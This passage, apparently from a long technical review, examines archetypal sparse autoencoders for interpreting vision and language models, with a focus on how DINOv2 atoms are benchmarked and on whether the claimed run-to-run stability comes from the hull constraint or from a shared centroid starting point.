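| RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.150 | 0.501 |

With 32,000 atoms, every archetypal version beats TopK on all three models, and the best is always δ = 1, the loosest constraint tested. The highest scores therefore don't depend on staying strictly inside the hull. With 512 atoms, δ = 1 does very badly on ConvNeXt. The constraint can't explain this, because a larger δ permits every dictionary that a smaller one does, so training must have led to a less well-aligned dictionary. Perhaps a small dictionary has to move its atoms further from the centroids to reconstruct the data well.

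### Would raw centroids do as well?

Training a classifier pushes each class's activations toward that class's vector, because this raises their dot product. The average of a cluster of rabbit activations therefore probably points roughly toward the rabbit vector before anyone trains an SAE. With 32,000 atoms and 32,000 centroids, an archetypal dictionary starts out as exactly the set of centroids. The benchmark doesn't include a row for the untrained centroids, which would show how much of the alignment comes from training the SAE.

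How the raw centroids would compare with the strict A-SAE depends on whether the atoms keep their original lengths in the scoring. The printed formula uses dot products, and an average of centroids can't have a larger dot product with a class vector than the best single centroid. If the lengths are kept, the full set of raw centroids must therefore score at least as high as any strict A-SAE.

The maximum score of 1 suggests that the scoring first scales every atom to length one. If so, averaging centroids can raise the score. For example, the centroids (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with the class vector (1, 0), while their average equals it. Training could then improve on the centroids, but it might not.

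On ResNet, the A-SAE scores 0.592 with 512 atoms, almost as much as with 32,000. This is also odd, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least 488 of them must share their best-matching atom with another class. One possible explanation is that the class vectors have a component in common, which a few atoms are enough to capture.

It is also unclear whether a good dictionary should score close to 1. If the rabbit vector were the sum of four equally strong, perpendicular directions for ears, face, body and paws, an atom for any one part would have a cosine of 0.5 with the rabbit vector. A dictionary that separated the parts perfectly would then score lower for this class than one with a single rabbit atom.

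### Collages with known contents

To create a test with known answers, Fel and colleagues used the image generator Midjourney to make twelve sets of objects, such as gems, birds and cocktails, with 9 to 20 objects in each set. From each set they made 4,000 collages of four different objects, half for training and half for testing. A vision model turned each collage into a single activation, and each dictionary had as many atoms as there were objects in the set.

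The test asks whether an atom's coefficient reveals whether a given object is present. For each object, the scoring chooses the atom and the threshold that give the most correct answers, and the accuracy is the share of collages it gets right. The averages over the twelve sets are:

| | DINOv2 | ResNet | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
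| Best non-archetypal method | 0.830 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| A-SAE | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| RA-SAE | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.959 |

Among the non-archetypal methods, semi-NMF did best on three models, and independent component analysis, another classical technique, did best on ResNet. The strict A-SAE did slightly better than the relaxed version on every model.

These accuracies look high even for the weak methods because most objects are missing from most collages. If a set has N objects, always answering "absent" is right in a share 1 − 4/N of cases:

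| Objects in the set | 9 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always answering "absent" | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The paper doesn't report N for each set, but the scores put an upper limit on it. Any method can match the "absent" baseline by using a threshold so high that its atom never counts as active, so no score should fall noticeably below that baseline. The lowest score on the flower collages is 0.610, which implies at most ten flowers. The same reasoning gives at most 13 landscapes, and at most about 17 objects in most of the other sets. These limits mean the average baseline is no higher than about 0.75.

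From a baseline of 0.75, TopK on DINOv2 covers about a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, and the A-SAE covers almost four fifths. K-means covers only 7%, as expected, because its code can mark only one atom for a collage of four objects. If the true baseline is lower, TopK's share is larger, but the A-SAE still leads by a wide margin, with about 5% of its answers wrong compared with about 19% for TopK.

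This is the paper's strongest evidence that archetypal dictionaries can separate concepts better. The result is somewhat surprising because no training image contains an object on its own. Suppose there are 17 objects, with perpendicular directions and equal strength. Averaging all the collages that contain one of them reduces each of the other 16 to 3/16 of its strength. This average has a cosine of 0.8 with the pure object, and no average of uncentred activations does better. However, the benchmark scores the codes, so an atom that contains traces of other objects can still score well if its coefficient rises and falls with the right object.

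The test is also much easier than real use in one respect. Its dictionaries have at most 20 atoms, far fewer than the number of dimensions, and the researchers know how many concepts there are, which nobody knows for a full vision model.

### What the atoms respond to

Fel and colleagues also examined individual atoms in a larger, 16,000-atom RA-SAE for DINOv2. One atom responds to the shadows of dogs, which they suggest may help the model estimate depth. Another responds to barbers but not to their customers, and a third to the edges of petals. Some atoms form clusters with related meanings, such as positions of hands, parts of animal faces, and the undersides of things as different as zebras and airplanes. The blog post also describes clusters for "left of" and "right of".

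For rabbits, the five most important RA-SAE atoms include separate ones for the ears, face, body and paws, while the TopK atoms mix these parts more. Fel and colleagues selected the examples and didn't ask people to rate a random sample of atoms from each method, so the examples don't show how often an RA-SAE atom is easier to understand than a TopK atom.

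## A 32,000-atom archetypal dictionary for DINOv2, October 2025

In October 2025, Fel and Wang released an archetypal dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2, twice the size of the one with atoms for dog shadows and barbers. They used it to study which concepts the model relies on for different tasks. The work also led them to a hypothesis about activations that, if correct, limits what an archetypal SAE can find.

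The version of DINOv2 they studied turns each image into 261 tokens. Of these, 256 represent patches of the image, one is a classification token, and four are "registers", extra tokens for information about the whole image. Fel and Wang ran k-means on the tokens of about 1.4 million ImageNet images and kept 128,000 centroids as candidate points. The result compares with the February 2025 experiment as follows:

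| | RA-SAE, February 2025 | Dictionary of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Active atoms per token | about 200 | 8 |
| Centroids | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| R² | 89.34% | above 88% |
| Stability | 0.927 | not reported |

The weight matrix W has 32,000 × 128,000 entries, or about 4.1 billion. That is 167 times as many as a free decoder of this width needs, and nearly 50 times the number of parameters in DINOv2-B, the model under study. W takes up 16.4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, or about 66 gigabytes with its gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for every weight. In return, each centroid averages only about 2,900 tokens, compared with 7,800 activations in the earlier work, so rare features should be less diluted.

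In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) also trained a 32,000-atom RA-SAE on DINOv2, which took only about 24 GPU-hours.

### Stability and the starting point

Fel and Wang chose an archetypal SAE for its stability, but they did not compare separate runs of the new dictionary. They describe its training only as "consistent with prior stability results", so the evidence for its stability is still the February 2025 score. It is unclear whether that score applies to the new dictionary, which differs from the earlier one in both its total number of atoms and its number of active atoms. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between ordinary SAEs fell with more atoms and rose with fewer active ones.

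It is also unclear how the dictionary was initialized. The preprint's abstract says it was "initialized at random", but the training details don't mention an initialization, and the version published at ICLR 2026 drops the phrase from its abstract. The published code for archetypal SAEs starts each atom at a centroid. If Fel and Wang used that code unchanged, their atoms started as 32,000 of the 128,000 centroids.

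If the weights in W were instead random numbers between 0 and 1 before rescaling, every atom would be a weighted average of all 128,000 centroids. Each atom's distance from the centroids' mean would be only about 1/600 of a typical centroid's length, so the atoms would start almost identical and coherence could hardly rise during training.

The claim is based on comparing the final atoms with random vectors whose directions are uniformly distributed. Fel and Wang say these vectors resemble a dictionary before training, but neither of the two initializations above would produce them. The comparison therefore shows that the final atoms are more alike than random vectors, but not that training caused this.

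The atoms' starting positions matter for the stability claim. If the atoms began at the centroids, Brzozowski and Chung's objection to shared starting points applies here too, but if they began at random, the score of 0.927 comes from a different procedure.

### What the dictionary showed about three tasks

Fel and Wang used linear probes to find which atoms matter for a task. A linear probe is a simple model that predicts outputs from DINOv2's activations, using one vector per output. An atom's importance for an output is its average coefficient times its dot product with that output's vector. For example, an atom with an average coefficient of 0.5 and a dot product of 2 with the vector for "rabbit" adds 1 to the average rabbit score.

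Classification used the widest range of atoms. For several animals, one of the three most important atoms was active almost everywhere in the image except on the animal. When Fel and Wang masked random parts of the image, hiding the animal reduced this atom's activity the most. They call such atoms "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a learned negation, roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". They warn that a heatmap of one could wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

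Feature absorption may be a simpler explanation for the apparent negation. Suppose every token in a rabbit image contains a component g, for "this image has a rabbit", and the tokens on the rabbit also contain r, for "rabbit here". If the dictionary has atoms for g + r and for g, the encoder can reconstruct a rabbit token with the first atom alone. The second atom is then active everywhere except on the rabbit, although g is present there too. The apparent negation would come from the sparse code, not from DINOv2. The ICLR version also mentions evidence spread over the rest of the image as an alternative to negation.

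For segmentation, which labels every pixel by object type, each of the 50 most important atoms responded to object outlines. For depth estimation, Fel and Wang altered images in five ways, such as blurring away shadows or warping the perspective, and recorded how the atoms' activity changed. The atoms fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes in fine texture. Many responded to more than one cue.

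Hundreds of atoms were active only on register tokens and responded to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur, while just one was exclusive to the classification token. Three atoms were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

### Which findings depend on the hull constraint

Most of these findings concern when atoms are active. The probes and masking tests don't require atoms to be averages of data, so researchers could also run them on an ordinary SAE. Fel and Wang say all their conclusions are conditional on this dictionary, so it remains open whether an ordinary SAE would show the same patterns.

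The findings about the dictionary's geometry depend much more on the constraint. Fel and Wang report that the atoms are more alike than random vectors and concentrate in relatively few directions. They take this as a sign that DINOv2 departs from the simple picture of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. But in the February 2025 comparison, also on DINOv2, both traits were stronger in the RA-SAE than in the TopK SAE. The choice of SAE alone can therefore produce much of this pattern. An unconstrained dictionary trained on the same tokens would be a better baseline than random vectors.

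Fel and Wang also tested whether atoms that are often active together point in similar directions. The correlation was only 0.28, so joint activity accounts for about 8% of the variation in similarity.

### Finding what image generators leave out

Bohacek and colleagues used their dictionary to compare real and generated images. They took 10,000 captioned images and had four image generators produce a new image from each caption. They then compared each atom's average coefficient on the real and generated images and converted the difference to a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no difference. They counted a concept as suppressed if its score was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9.

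All four generators had a longer tail of missing concepts than of exaggerated ones. The skewness of the scores ranged from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had similar gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 between their scores. Version 1.5 had lower correlations with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46).

To check individual results, Bohacek and colleagues had a language model write 50 prompts for a suppressed concept and generated five images per prompt. Kandinsky generally failed to draw a bird feeder, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally failed to draw a glossy DVD, although each model could draw the object the other had trouble with. This is good evidence that those two atoms track real objects, whether or not a second training run would find them again. But the check covers only a few selected concepts, and the SAE was trained on photographs,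 so a low coefficient could sometimes reflect a generated image's style.

### Activations as sums of mixtures

The geometry of the atoms and tokens led Fel and Wang to propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. The Minkowski sum of two shapes is the set of all points that one can reach by adding a point of the first to a point of the second. For instance, a horizontal and a vertical line segment add up to a rectangle. According to the hypothesis, archetypes come in groups, and an activation x is a sum of convex mixtures from a few of them:

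x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ, where each p is a weighted average of the archetypes in one group

One group might contain animals, another colours and a third textures. A token on a brown rabbit would then be the sum of a point near "rabbit", a point near "brown" and a point near "fluffy".

The main motivation is how transformers such as DINOv2 combine information from different tokens. An attention head computes a value vector for each token. Its output for each token is a weighted average of all the value vectors, so it lies in their convex hull. An attention layer has several heads, multiplies each head's output by a matrix, and adds the results. Fel and Wang prove that the layer's output is therefore a sum of convex mixtures, one per head.

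The proof doesn't establish the hypothesis for DINOv2's activations. The hypothesis requires archetypes that many images share, but the value vectors depend on the image, so each image has its own hulls. A transformer also adds each attention output to the token's previous activation and passes the result through further non-linear steps, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Ten archetypes per image

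Fel and Wang also tested the simplest case of the hypothesis, with a single group of archetypes, by fitting classical archetypal analysis to the tokens of individual images. With about ten archetypes per image, it reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE. They find this striking because archetypal analysis has stricter constraints, including that codes sum to one.

But the comparison gives archetypal analysis a large advantage, since it can choose new archetypes for every image, while the SAE must use one dictionary for all of them. It is also weak evidence for convexity. Mixtures of ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components, fitted to the same image, would reconstruct the tokens at least as well. The result shows that the tokens of one image vary in only a few main ways, but not that they form a shape with archetypes at its corners or that each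 token is a sum of several mixtures.

Two other tests have similar limits. In one, straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through a chain of neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. The second result largely follows from how the paths are constructed, since each step runs between real tokens. In the other test, Fel and Wang clustered the archetypes by how often they occurred together and saw distinct blocks, as the hypothesis predicts, but clustering tends to make blocks stand out.

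Fel and Wang describe the tests as "preliminary evidence rather than definitive proof" and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

### Why activations alone can't identify the archetypes

Even if the hypothesis is correct, the activations of one layer generally don't determine the archetypes. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles that point in opposite directions. Data that fill the hexagon fit three groups of two archetypes and two groups of three equally well. (Fel and Wang's general proof is too quick, because it assumes that one can subtract one shape from another more freely than is possible. A triangle, for instance, splits only into smaller triangles of the same shape. The hexagon is enough to show that the problem is real.)

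The positions of the archetypes are ambiguous too, because moving all the archetypes of one group by some vector and all those of another group by the opposite vector leaves every sum unchanged. Fel and Wang suggest that attention weights and earlier layers might provide the missing information.

### What this means for archetypal SAEs

Each atom in an archetypal SAE is an average of whole activations, so it contains a contribution from every group that is always present. For example, let rabbit, fox, brown and white be perpendicular vectors r, f, b and w of length one, and let each activation be the sum of an animal and a colour. Every average of activations then has a total colour weight of one. The closest possible atom to r is r + (b + w)/2, the average of a brown rabbit and a white rabbit, and its cosine with r is 0.82.

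Centering removes the colour. If all four combinations are equally common, the average of the two rabbits becomes:

r + (b + w)/2 − (r + f + b + w)/2 = (r − f)/2

This atom represents "rabbit rather than fox", and its cosine with r is 0.71. The average of the two foxes is its exact opposite, which could explain some of the opposite pairs of atoms that Fel and Wang found. No method that uses only the centred data can recover the pure rabbit vector, because those data vary only along r − f and b − w.

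The hull constraint allows the contrast atom but doesn't favour it. An atom for "brown rabbit" is also an average of data points, and it reconstructs every brown rabbit with a single coefficient. Three groups of ten archetypes contain only 30 archetypes but allow 1,000 combinations of one from each group, so a large, very sparse dictionary could fill up with combinations. A method that followed the hypothesis would need a separate hull for each group.

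Fel, Kowal and Byun take a step towards working with groups in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Their method decomposes activations into subspaces of several dimensions instead of single directions, and they report that most concepts in the vision models they studied have more than one dimension.

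## The 2026 ablations: hull constraint or shared starting point

In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung argued that separate runs of an archetypal SAE agree because they all start from the same dictionary. To test this, they trained an ordinary TopK SAE from that same dictionary, without the hull constraint. Two TopK runs agreed more closely than two archetypal runs did, and the TopK runs also reconstructed the data better.

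### The same dictionary before training

Because the published code starts each atom at one of the centroids, two archetypal runs with the same centroids have a stability of exactly 1 before the first training step. Two ordinary SAEs with 2,000 random atoms each in 768 dimensions start at about 0.1. So if the 2025 experiments on DINOv2 used these initializations, training raised the stability of TopK runs from about 0.1 to 0.542 and lowered that of archetypal runs from 1 to 0.927.

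Fel and colleagues changed only the random seed between runs. In an ordinary SAE, the seed sets the initial weights of both the encoder and the decoder, but in an archetypal SAE it sets only the encoder's.

Fel and colleagues also report a similar trend after changing 5% or 10% of the dataset. Rerunning k-means on each altered dataset would have given the archetypal runs slightly different starting points, but they don't mention computing new centroids or report a separate archetypal score for this test.

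A shared starting point had caused a similar problem before. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features between SAEs for neighbouring layers of the language model Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. DeepMind's interpretability team later told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

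### Stability and stabilization

Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" to mean agreement between two runs at the end of training, and "stabilization" to mean the convergence of runs that began from different dictionaries. A shared start can produce stability without any stabilization. For example, two runs that start from the same centroids with a decoder learning rate of zero would keep those centroids and have a perfect stability of 1.

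They argue that interpretability research needs stabilization. If runs with unrelated starting points learn the same atom, something in the data probably caused it, which is a reason to think the atom reflects the network rather than the training run. Agreement between runs that shared a starting point gives no such reason.

Stability from a shared start is still useful in practice, because two laboratories with the same centroids would get similar atoms and could reuse each other's labels. Sharing one finished dictionary would be simpler, though. Stability also doesn't prove that an atom is correct, since every run could converge on the same wrong atom.

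### An ordinary SAE with the archetypal start

For their main test, Brzozowski and Chung used the notebook that Fel and colleagues had published as a minimal example. It trains SAEs on DINOv2's activations for images of rabbits. They repeated the test on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with text from the WikiText-103 dataset. In both cases they subtracted the mean activation, trained for 20 epochs and used consistent seeds across the conditions. The distance in the table is one minus the stability, so a lower value means closer agreement:

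| | DINOv2, distance | DINOv2, R² | Pythia, distance | Pythia, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, centroid start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal SAE without its constraint, centroid start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE, centroid start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The archetypal SAE was more consistent between runs than the ordinary SAE with a random start, as in 2025, though only slightly on Pythia. The ordinary SAE that started from the centroids was more consistent than both. On DINOv2 its stability was 0.932, about the same as the 0.927 that Fel and colleagues reported for the RA-SAE in a much larger experiment.

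Replacing the random start with centroids reduced the distance by 0.365 on DINOv2 and by 0.088 on Pythia. Adding the constraint then increased it by 0.175 and 0.058. In both experiments, the archetypal SAE's advantage over the random-start SAE therefore came entirely from the centroids, and the constraint reduced it.

The constraint also made reconstruction worse. The effect on DINOv2 was small, but on Pythia the unexplained variance rose from 8.6% to 24.2%. Starting from centroids by itself made reconstruction slightly worse on Pythia, where the random-start SAE left only 6.3% of the variance unexplained. The Pythia result differs from the 2025 results, in which the RA-SAE reconstructed DINOv2's activations almost as well as TopK.

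### Why two of the conditions give identical results

The last two rows of the table describe the same experiment, implemented as two different programs. To remove the constraint, Brzozowski and Chung froze W and lifted the limit δ on the correction Λ. This made Λ a free dictionary that started at the centroids.

Freezing W at the identity and letting Λ take any value would have the same effect. The dictionary would then be D = C + Λ, where C is fixed and Λ starts at zero. Any change to Λ changes D by the same amount, so the gradient for Λ equals the gradient for a free dictionary. With the same starting point, seeds and batches, the two training runs produce the same dictionary at every step.

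Brzozowski and Chung say that the results match by construction. The match is a useful check on their code, but it leaves the table with three distinct conditions rather than four. The missing combination is an archetypal SAE with a random start, which they tested separately.

The ablations also lack an ordinary SAE whose two runs start from the same random dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that centroids help because they lie near dense regions of the data, so atoms that start there move less during training and are less affected by the order of the batches. But their centroid runs also shared a starting point. Runs that shared a random dictionary would show how much agreement comes from sharing alone.

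### How far constrained atoms can move

The constraint reduced agreement, which is possible because δ limits only the corrections and so doesn't guarantee that the atoms stay near their common start. The 2δ bound that Brzozowski and Chung claim fails once the weights differ between runs.

Suppose an atom starts at the centroid (10, 0) in both runs. In the first run it stays there. In the second, half of its weight moves to the centroid (0, 10), which puts the atom at (5, 5). The two atoms are 7.1 apart, even though the correction is zero in both runs. With δ = 1, the supposed limit is 2. Their cosine distance is 0.29, more than the average in either experiment.

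The table suggests that the weights moved. If they had stayed at the identity, the runs would differ only in their corrections, and each correction can turn an atom of length R by at most arcsin(δ/R). With δ = 1, the library's default, corrections could produce the average distance of 0.243 on DINOv2 only if some centroids were shorter than about 2.9. For Pythia's 0.170, the limit is about 3.4. A standardized activation of this size is typically 27.7 long. The comparison is rough because centroids are shorter than single activations and these experiments centred the data without standardizing it.

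The optimizer may explain why the weights move so easily. In their longer experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung used 4,096 centroids and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0003. Adam scales each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients, so even a weight with a tiny gradient can change by about 0.0003 in one step. The paper does not calculate the combined effect, but if half of the 4,095 zero weights in a row rise by this much, they gain 0.61 in total. After rescaling, the atom's own centroid keeps only 62% of the weight.

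By contrast, if all 768 coordinates of a free atom change by 0.0003, the atom moves only 0.008. The earliest steps in the actual run were even smaller, because the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1,000 steps, but small steps add up. On centred data, a mixture of thousands of centroids largely cancels out, so a constrained atom becomes shorter and the correction Λ can turn it more easily. A constrained atom could therefore drift away from its starting point sooner than a free one.

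### Random starts over 50 million tokens

To test whether the constraint makes different starts converge, Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs from random starts on Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 4,096 atoms, with K = 20 and δ = 1, and trained on 50 million tokens of the Pile in about 24,400 steps. The centroids came from k-means on 500,000 tokens, after centering. For each run, they drew new random weights W and corrections Λ but kept the same centroids.

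Every 100 steps, they measured the average cosine distance from each atom in one run to its nearest neighbour in the other. This takes much less computation than one-to-one matching and never gives a larger distance. The results were approximately:

| | Distance at the start | Distance after 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE, random start | high | 0.17 |
| Archetypal SAE, random start | 0.88 | 0.35 |
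| Archetypal SAE, centroid start | 0 | 0 |

The paper gives no starting value for the ordinary SAE, but two sets of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 0.87 apart. With random starts, each method's dictionaries therefore began about equally far apart, and they moved closer together during training. The ordinary SAE's dictionaries ended half as far apart as the archetypal SAE's.

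Brzozowski and Chung say that the archetypal SAE converged at about half the ordinary SAE's rate. This is accurate if "rate" means the proportional decline in distance. In absolute terms the difference is smaller, since the archetypal distance fell by 0.53 and the ordinary one by about 0.70.

The paper calls this test "decisive", which is too strong because the random start may have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. The paper doesn't say which distribution the random weights came from. If they were uniform between 0 and 1 before rescaling, each atom's averaged part would start only about 1/110 of a typical centroid's length from the centroids' mean. Centering puts that mean close to the origin, so to build a long atom in a useful direction, training would first have to shift most of the weight from thousands of centroids onto a few. The atoms of an ordinary SAE don't have this problem.

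Because the averages were so short, the random corrections probably determined most of the atoms' initial directions. That would fit the starting distance of 0.88, which is almost exactly what random directions give. Since δ = 1 on centred data allows every atom of length one, the constraint didn't exclude the directions that the ordinary SAE found. The slower convergence must therefore come from how gradient descent moves W and Λ, and a better random start might have changed it.

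Starting each atom at a randomly chosen centroid instead would not have given the runs different starting dictionaries, because this experiment had exactly as many centroids as atoms. The same atoms would only have been in a different order, and the distance would still be zero. With 32,000 centroids for 2,000 atoms, as in the 2025 comparison on DINOv2, each run could start from a different selection.

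The training was also short. Paulo and Belrose used 160 times as many tokens for their main comparison on the same model. They also found that agreement rose with longer training. The archetypal SAE might or might not have caught up with more training.

The result for the centroid start is puzzling. Brzozowski and Chung describe the distance as "flat at zero throughout", yet in their main test an archetypal SAE on Pythia, also with a centroid start, ended at 0.170. The nearest-neighbour measure is more lenient, and the two experiments used different text and settings, but two runs with different encoders should still drift apart at least slightly. A distance of exactly zero would be normal if the two runs shared their encoder weights and batches as well as their centroids. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument about the start, which requires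 only that the distance be zero before training.

### How a shared offset raises the score

Brzozowski and Chung's other objection is to cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two atoms as seen from the origin. If all atoms share a large component, even unrelated ones point in similar directions. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding a third coordinate of 3 to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), whose cosine similarity is 0.9. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth, however far apart they are.

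Archetypal atoms can easily acquire such an offset, because averages of uncentred activations contain the mean activation. This is why centring lowered the average cosine between centroids from 0.298 (DINOv2) and 0.362 (Pythia) to about zero. The DINOv2 centroids came from the rabbit images, so part of their offset may be shared only by rabbit images, and the average cosine before centring could be lower for all of ImageNet.

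According to Brzozowski and Chung, the offset makes any two centroids appear closer by 0.30 to 0.36. That is true on average for unrelated centroids, but the effect is smaller for atoms that already match. Suppose the offset accounts for a share s of each atom's squared length, and the rest of two matched atoms has a cosine of c. Their full cosine is then:

s + (1 − s)c

With s = 0.298, the offset has the following effect:

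| Cosine without the offset | Cosine with the offset |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1 |

The stable ranks that Fel and colleagues report limit how much an offset could have contributed to their stability scores. No single direction accounts for more than 17% of the squared length of the RA-SAE's dictionary, or more than 0.7% of TopK's, so an offset could have raised the RA-SAE's score much more than TopK's.

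To see by how much, suppose that every atom has length one and that both runs have the same stable rank. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the components of the i-th pair of matched atoms along some direction. That direction contributes the average of the products aᵢbᵢ to the stability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average of aᵢbᵢ ≤ √(average of aᵢ²) × √(average of bᵢ²) ≤ √0.17 × √0.17 = 0.17

A single shared direction can thus contribute at most 0.17 of the 0.927, so the other directions must contribute at least 0.757. If the offset made up 17% of every atom's squared length, the remaining parts of matched atoms would need an average cosine of about 0.91. Removing the offset would therefore leave the RA-SAE's score far above TopK's 0.542.

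The cosine problem is real, and centering the data is a sensible precaution, but the problem can't explain the 2025 result by itself. A shared starting point could, because it makes atoms agree in every direction. Brzozowski and Chung also say that their main conclusion doesn't depend on the cosine problem.

### The preprocessing in the paper and in the code

Fel and colleagues say they standardized the data, which would have removed the offset. But Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the Overcomplete library, so they concluded that the reported stability scores were computed on unstandardized data.

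The audit supports this conclusion for the notebook, but less clearly for the published tables, which cover all of ImageNet rather than one class of images and may have come from other scripts. The lack of any mention of standardization in the library isn't strong evidence either, because in the Kempner Institute's usage example the user supplies the candidate points and can standardize the data beforehand.

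Uncentred data could explain the dominant direction in the RA-SAE's dictionary, but training can produce one in other ways. Fel and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the preprocessing code for the main experiments.

Brzozowski and Chung also object to standardization itself, at least for language models. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changes angles in a way that depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 4 and the second of 1, the division turns them into (0.25, 1) and (0.25, −1), which have a cosine of −0.88. The coordinates of a language model's main activations are largely arbitrary, so there is little reason to prefer the angles they give.

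They add that standardization changes the space in which the hull is defined. The same mixtures of a given set of candidates remain available, though, because standardizing a weighted average of points gives the same weighted average of the standardized points. Standardization does change the k-means clusters, the reconstruction error and the stability score, which all depend on distances or angles.

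The audit also covered Song and colleagues' code. One global seed fixed the batch order, but each SAE had its own seed for its initial weights. Their stability scores therefore do compare runs with different initial weights.

### What remains uncertain

Fel and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to the critique. In September 2026, their blog post still credited the hull constraint with the gain in stability.

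It is unclear how far the new experiments apply to the original archetypal SAE experiments. Brzozowski and Chung tested one class of images and one layer of one language model, and they didn't vary the settings. Each distance in their table compares only two runs, so we can't tell how much it would vary with other seeds. This matters most for Pythia, where the archetypal SAE and the random-start SAE differ by only 0.03. The larger differences on DINOv2 are less likely to be due to chance.

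The small DINOv2 experiment also doesn't closely reproduce the 2025 result. Its R² is about 0.57 at best, compared with 0.89 in 2025. The ordinary SAE has similar stability in both, at 0.567 and 0.542, but the archetypal SAE reaches only 0.757, compared with 0.927 in 2025. Centering doesn't seem to explain this gap, because by the formula above, an offset with s = 0.298 would raise 0.757 to only about 0.83. Something else in the larger experiment made archetypal runs agree more, perhaps the greater number of centroids, the amount of data or the denser codes. The constraint may help under those conditions.

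However, the objection to the 2025 comparison doesn't depend on the new experiments. If the archetypal runs shared a starting dictionary and the TopK runs didn't, the comparison varied both the hull constraint and the starting dictionary, so we can't tell from its result which one mattered. The ablations show that a shared start can be enough to produce this level of agreement, at least on a small dataset.

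Brzozowski and Chung, who proposed a rival method for stable SAEs, criticize only the stability claim. They say the hull constraint may still be useful for keeping atoms to a moderate length, for visualization, or for describing atoms as combinations of representative examples.

### What a fair test would vary

A fair test would separate the constraint from the start by combining each kind of start with both kinds of dictionary. Only some of these combinations have results in the work of Brzozowski and Chung:

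| Initial dictionaries of the two runs | Ordinary SAE | Archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Different random dictionaries | DINOv2 and Pythia | Pythia only |
| The same random dictionary | none | none |
| The same centroids | DINOv2 and Pythia | DINOv2 and Pythia |
| Different centroids | none | none |

The last row would be the best test of the archetypal method as people might use it. Two groups working independently would each run k-means with their own seed, and probably on their own sample of the data. Their centroids would differ somewhat before training, so the test would need to report both the initial and final distances. If archetypal SAEs then converged more than ordinary SAEs with the same centroids, the extra convergence would be due to the constraint.

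It would also help to report how far each atom ends up from its starting centroid. If the atoms barely move, the runs have kept their initial agreement, but if they move far and still agree, the agreement must come from the data. This requires no additional training, only a saved copy of the initial dictionary.

The ablations also need to vary δ in proportion to the length of the centroids. A strict A-SAE, with δ = 0, would show the effect of the hull alone. A failure to stabilize at δ = 1 is only weak evidence about versions with a smaller δ.

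Other settings should be the same for every method. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies of consistency have used different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures, which makes their results hard to compare. It therefore compares seven methods on two vision models and two language models, each with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. Archetypal SAEs were not among the seven, but the same design would suit them. Each setting would also need several runs. Four runs, as in the 2025 experiments, give six pairs to compare and some idea of how much the pairs vary.

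A much smaller experiment could settle much of the question by repeating the 2025 comparison on all of ImageNet with an ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the same 2,000 centroids as the RA-SAE. If its stability were near 0.927, the shared start would be enough to explain the original result. If its stability stayed near 0.542, the constraint must have helped preserve the agreement between runs, but this wouldn't show that the constraint makes runs with different starts converge on similar dictionaries.

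## Run-to-run agreement without the hull constraint, and agreement of codes

The archetypal SAE's gain in stability on DINOv2, from 0.542 to 0.927, depends on the baseline as much as on the archetypal score. In 2026, several groups trained SAEs with free atoms, and some of these had run-to-run agreement much higher than 0.542. A few groups also measured whether two runs use the same atoms for the same input, which comparing dictionaries can't show.

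### A higher TopK score on DINOv2

Nelson and colleagues report a stability of 0.836 for ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2, with a different seed for each run. Against that baseline, the archetypal score would be a gain of 0.09 instead of 0.39. But the two TopK results come from quite different experiments:

| | Fel and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues |
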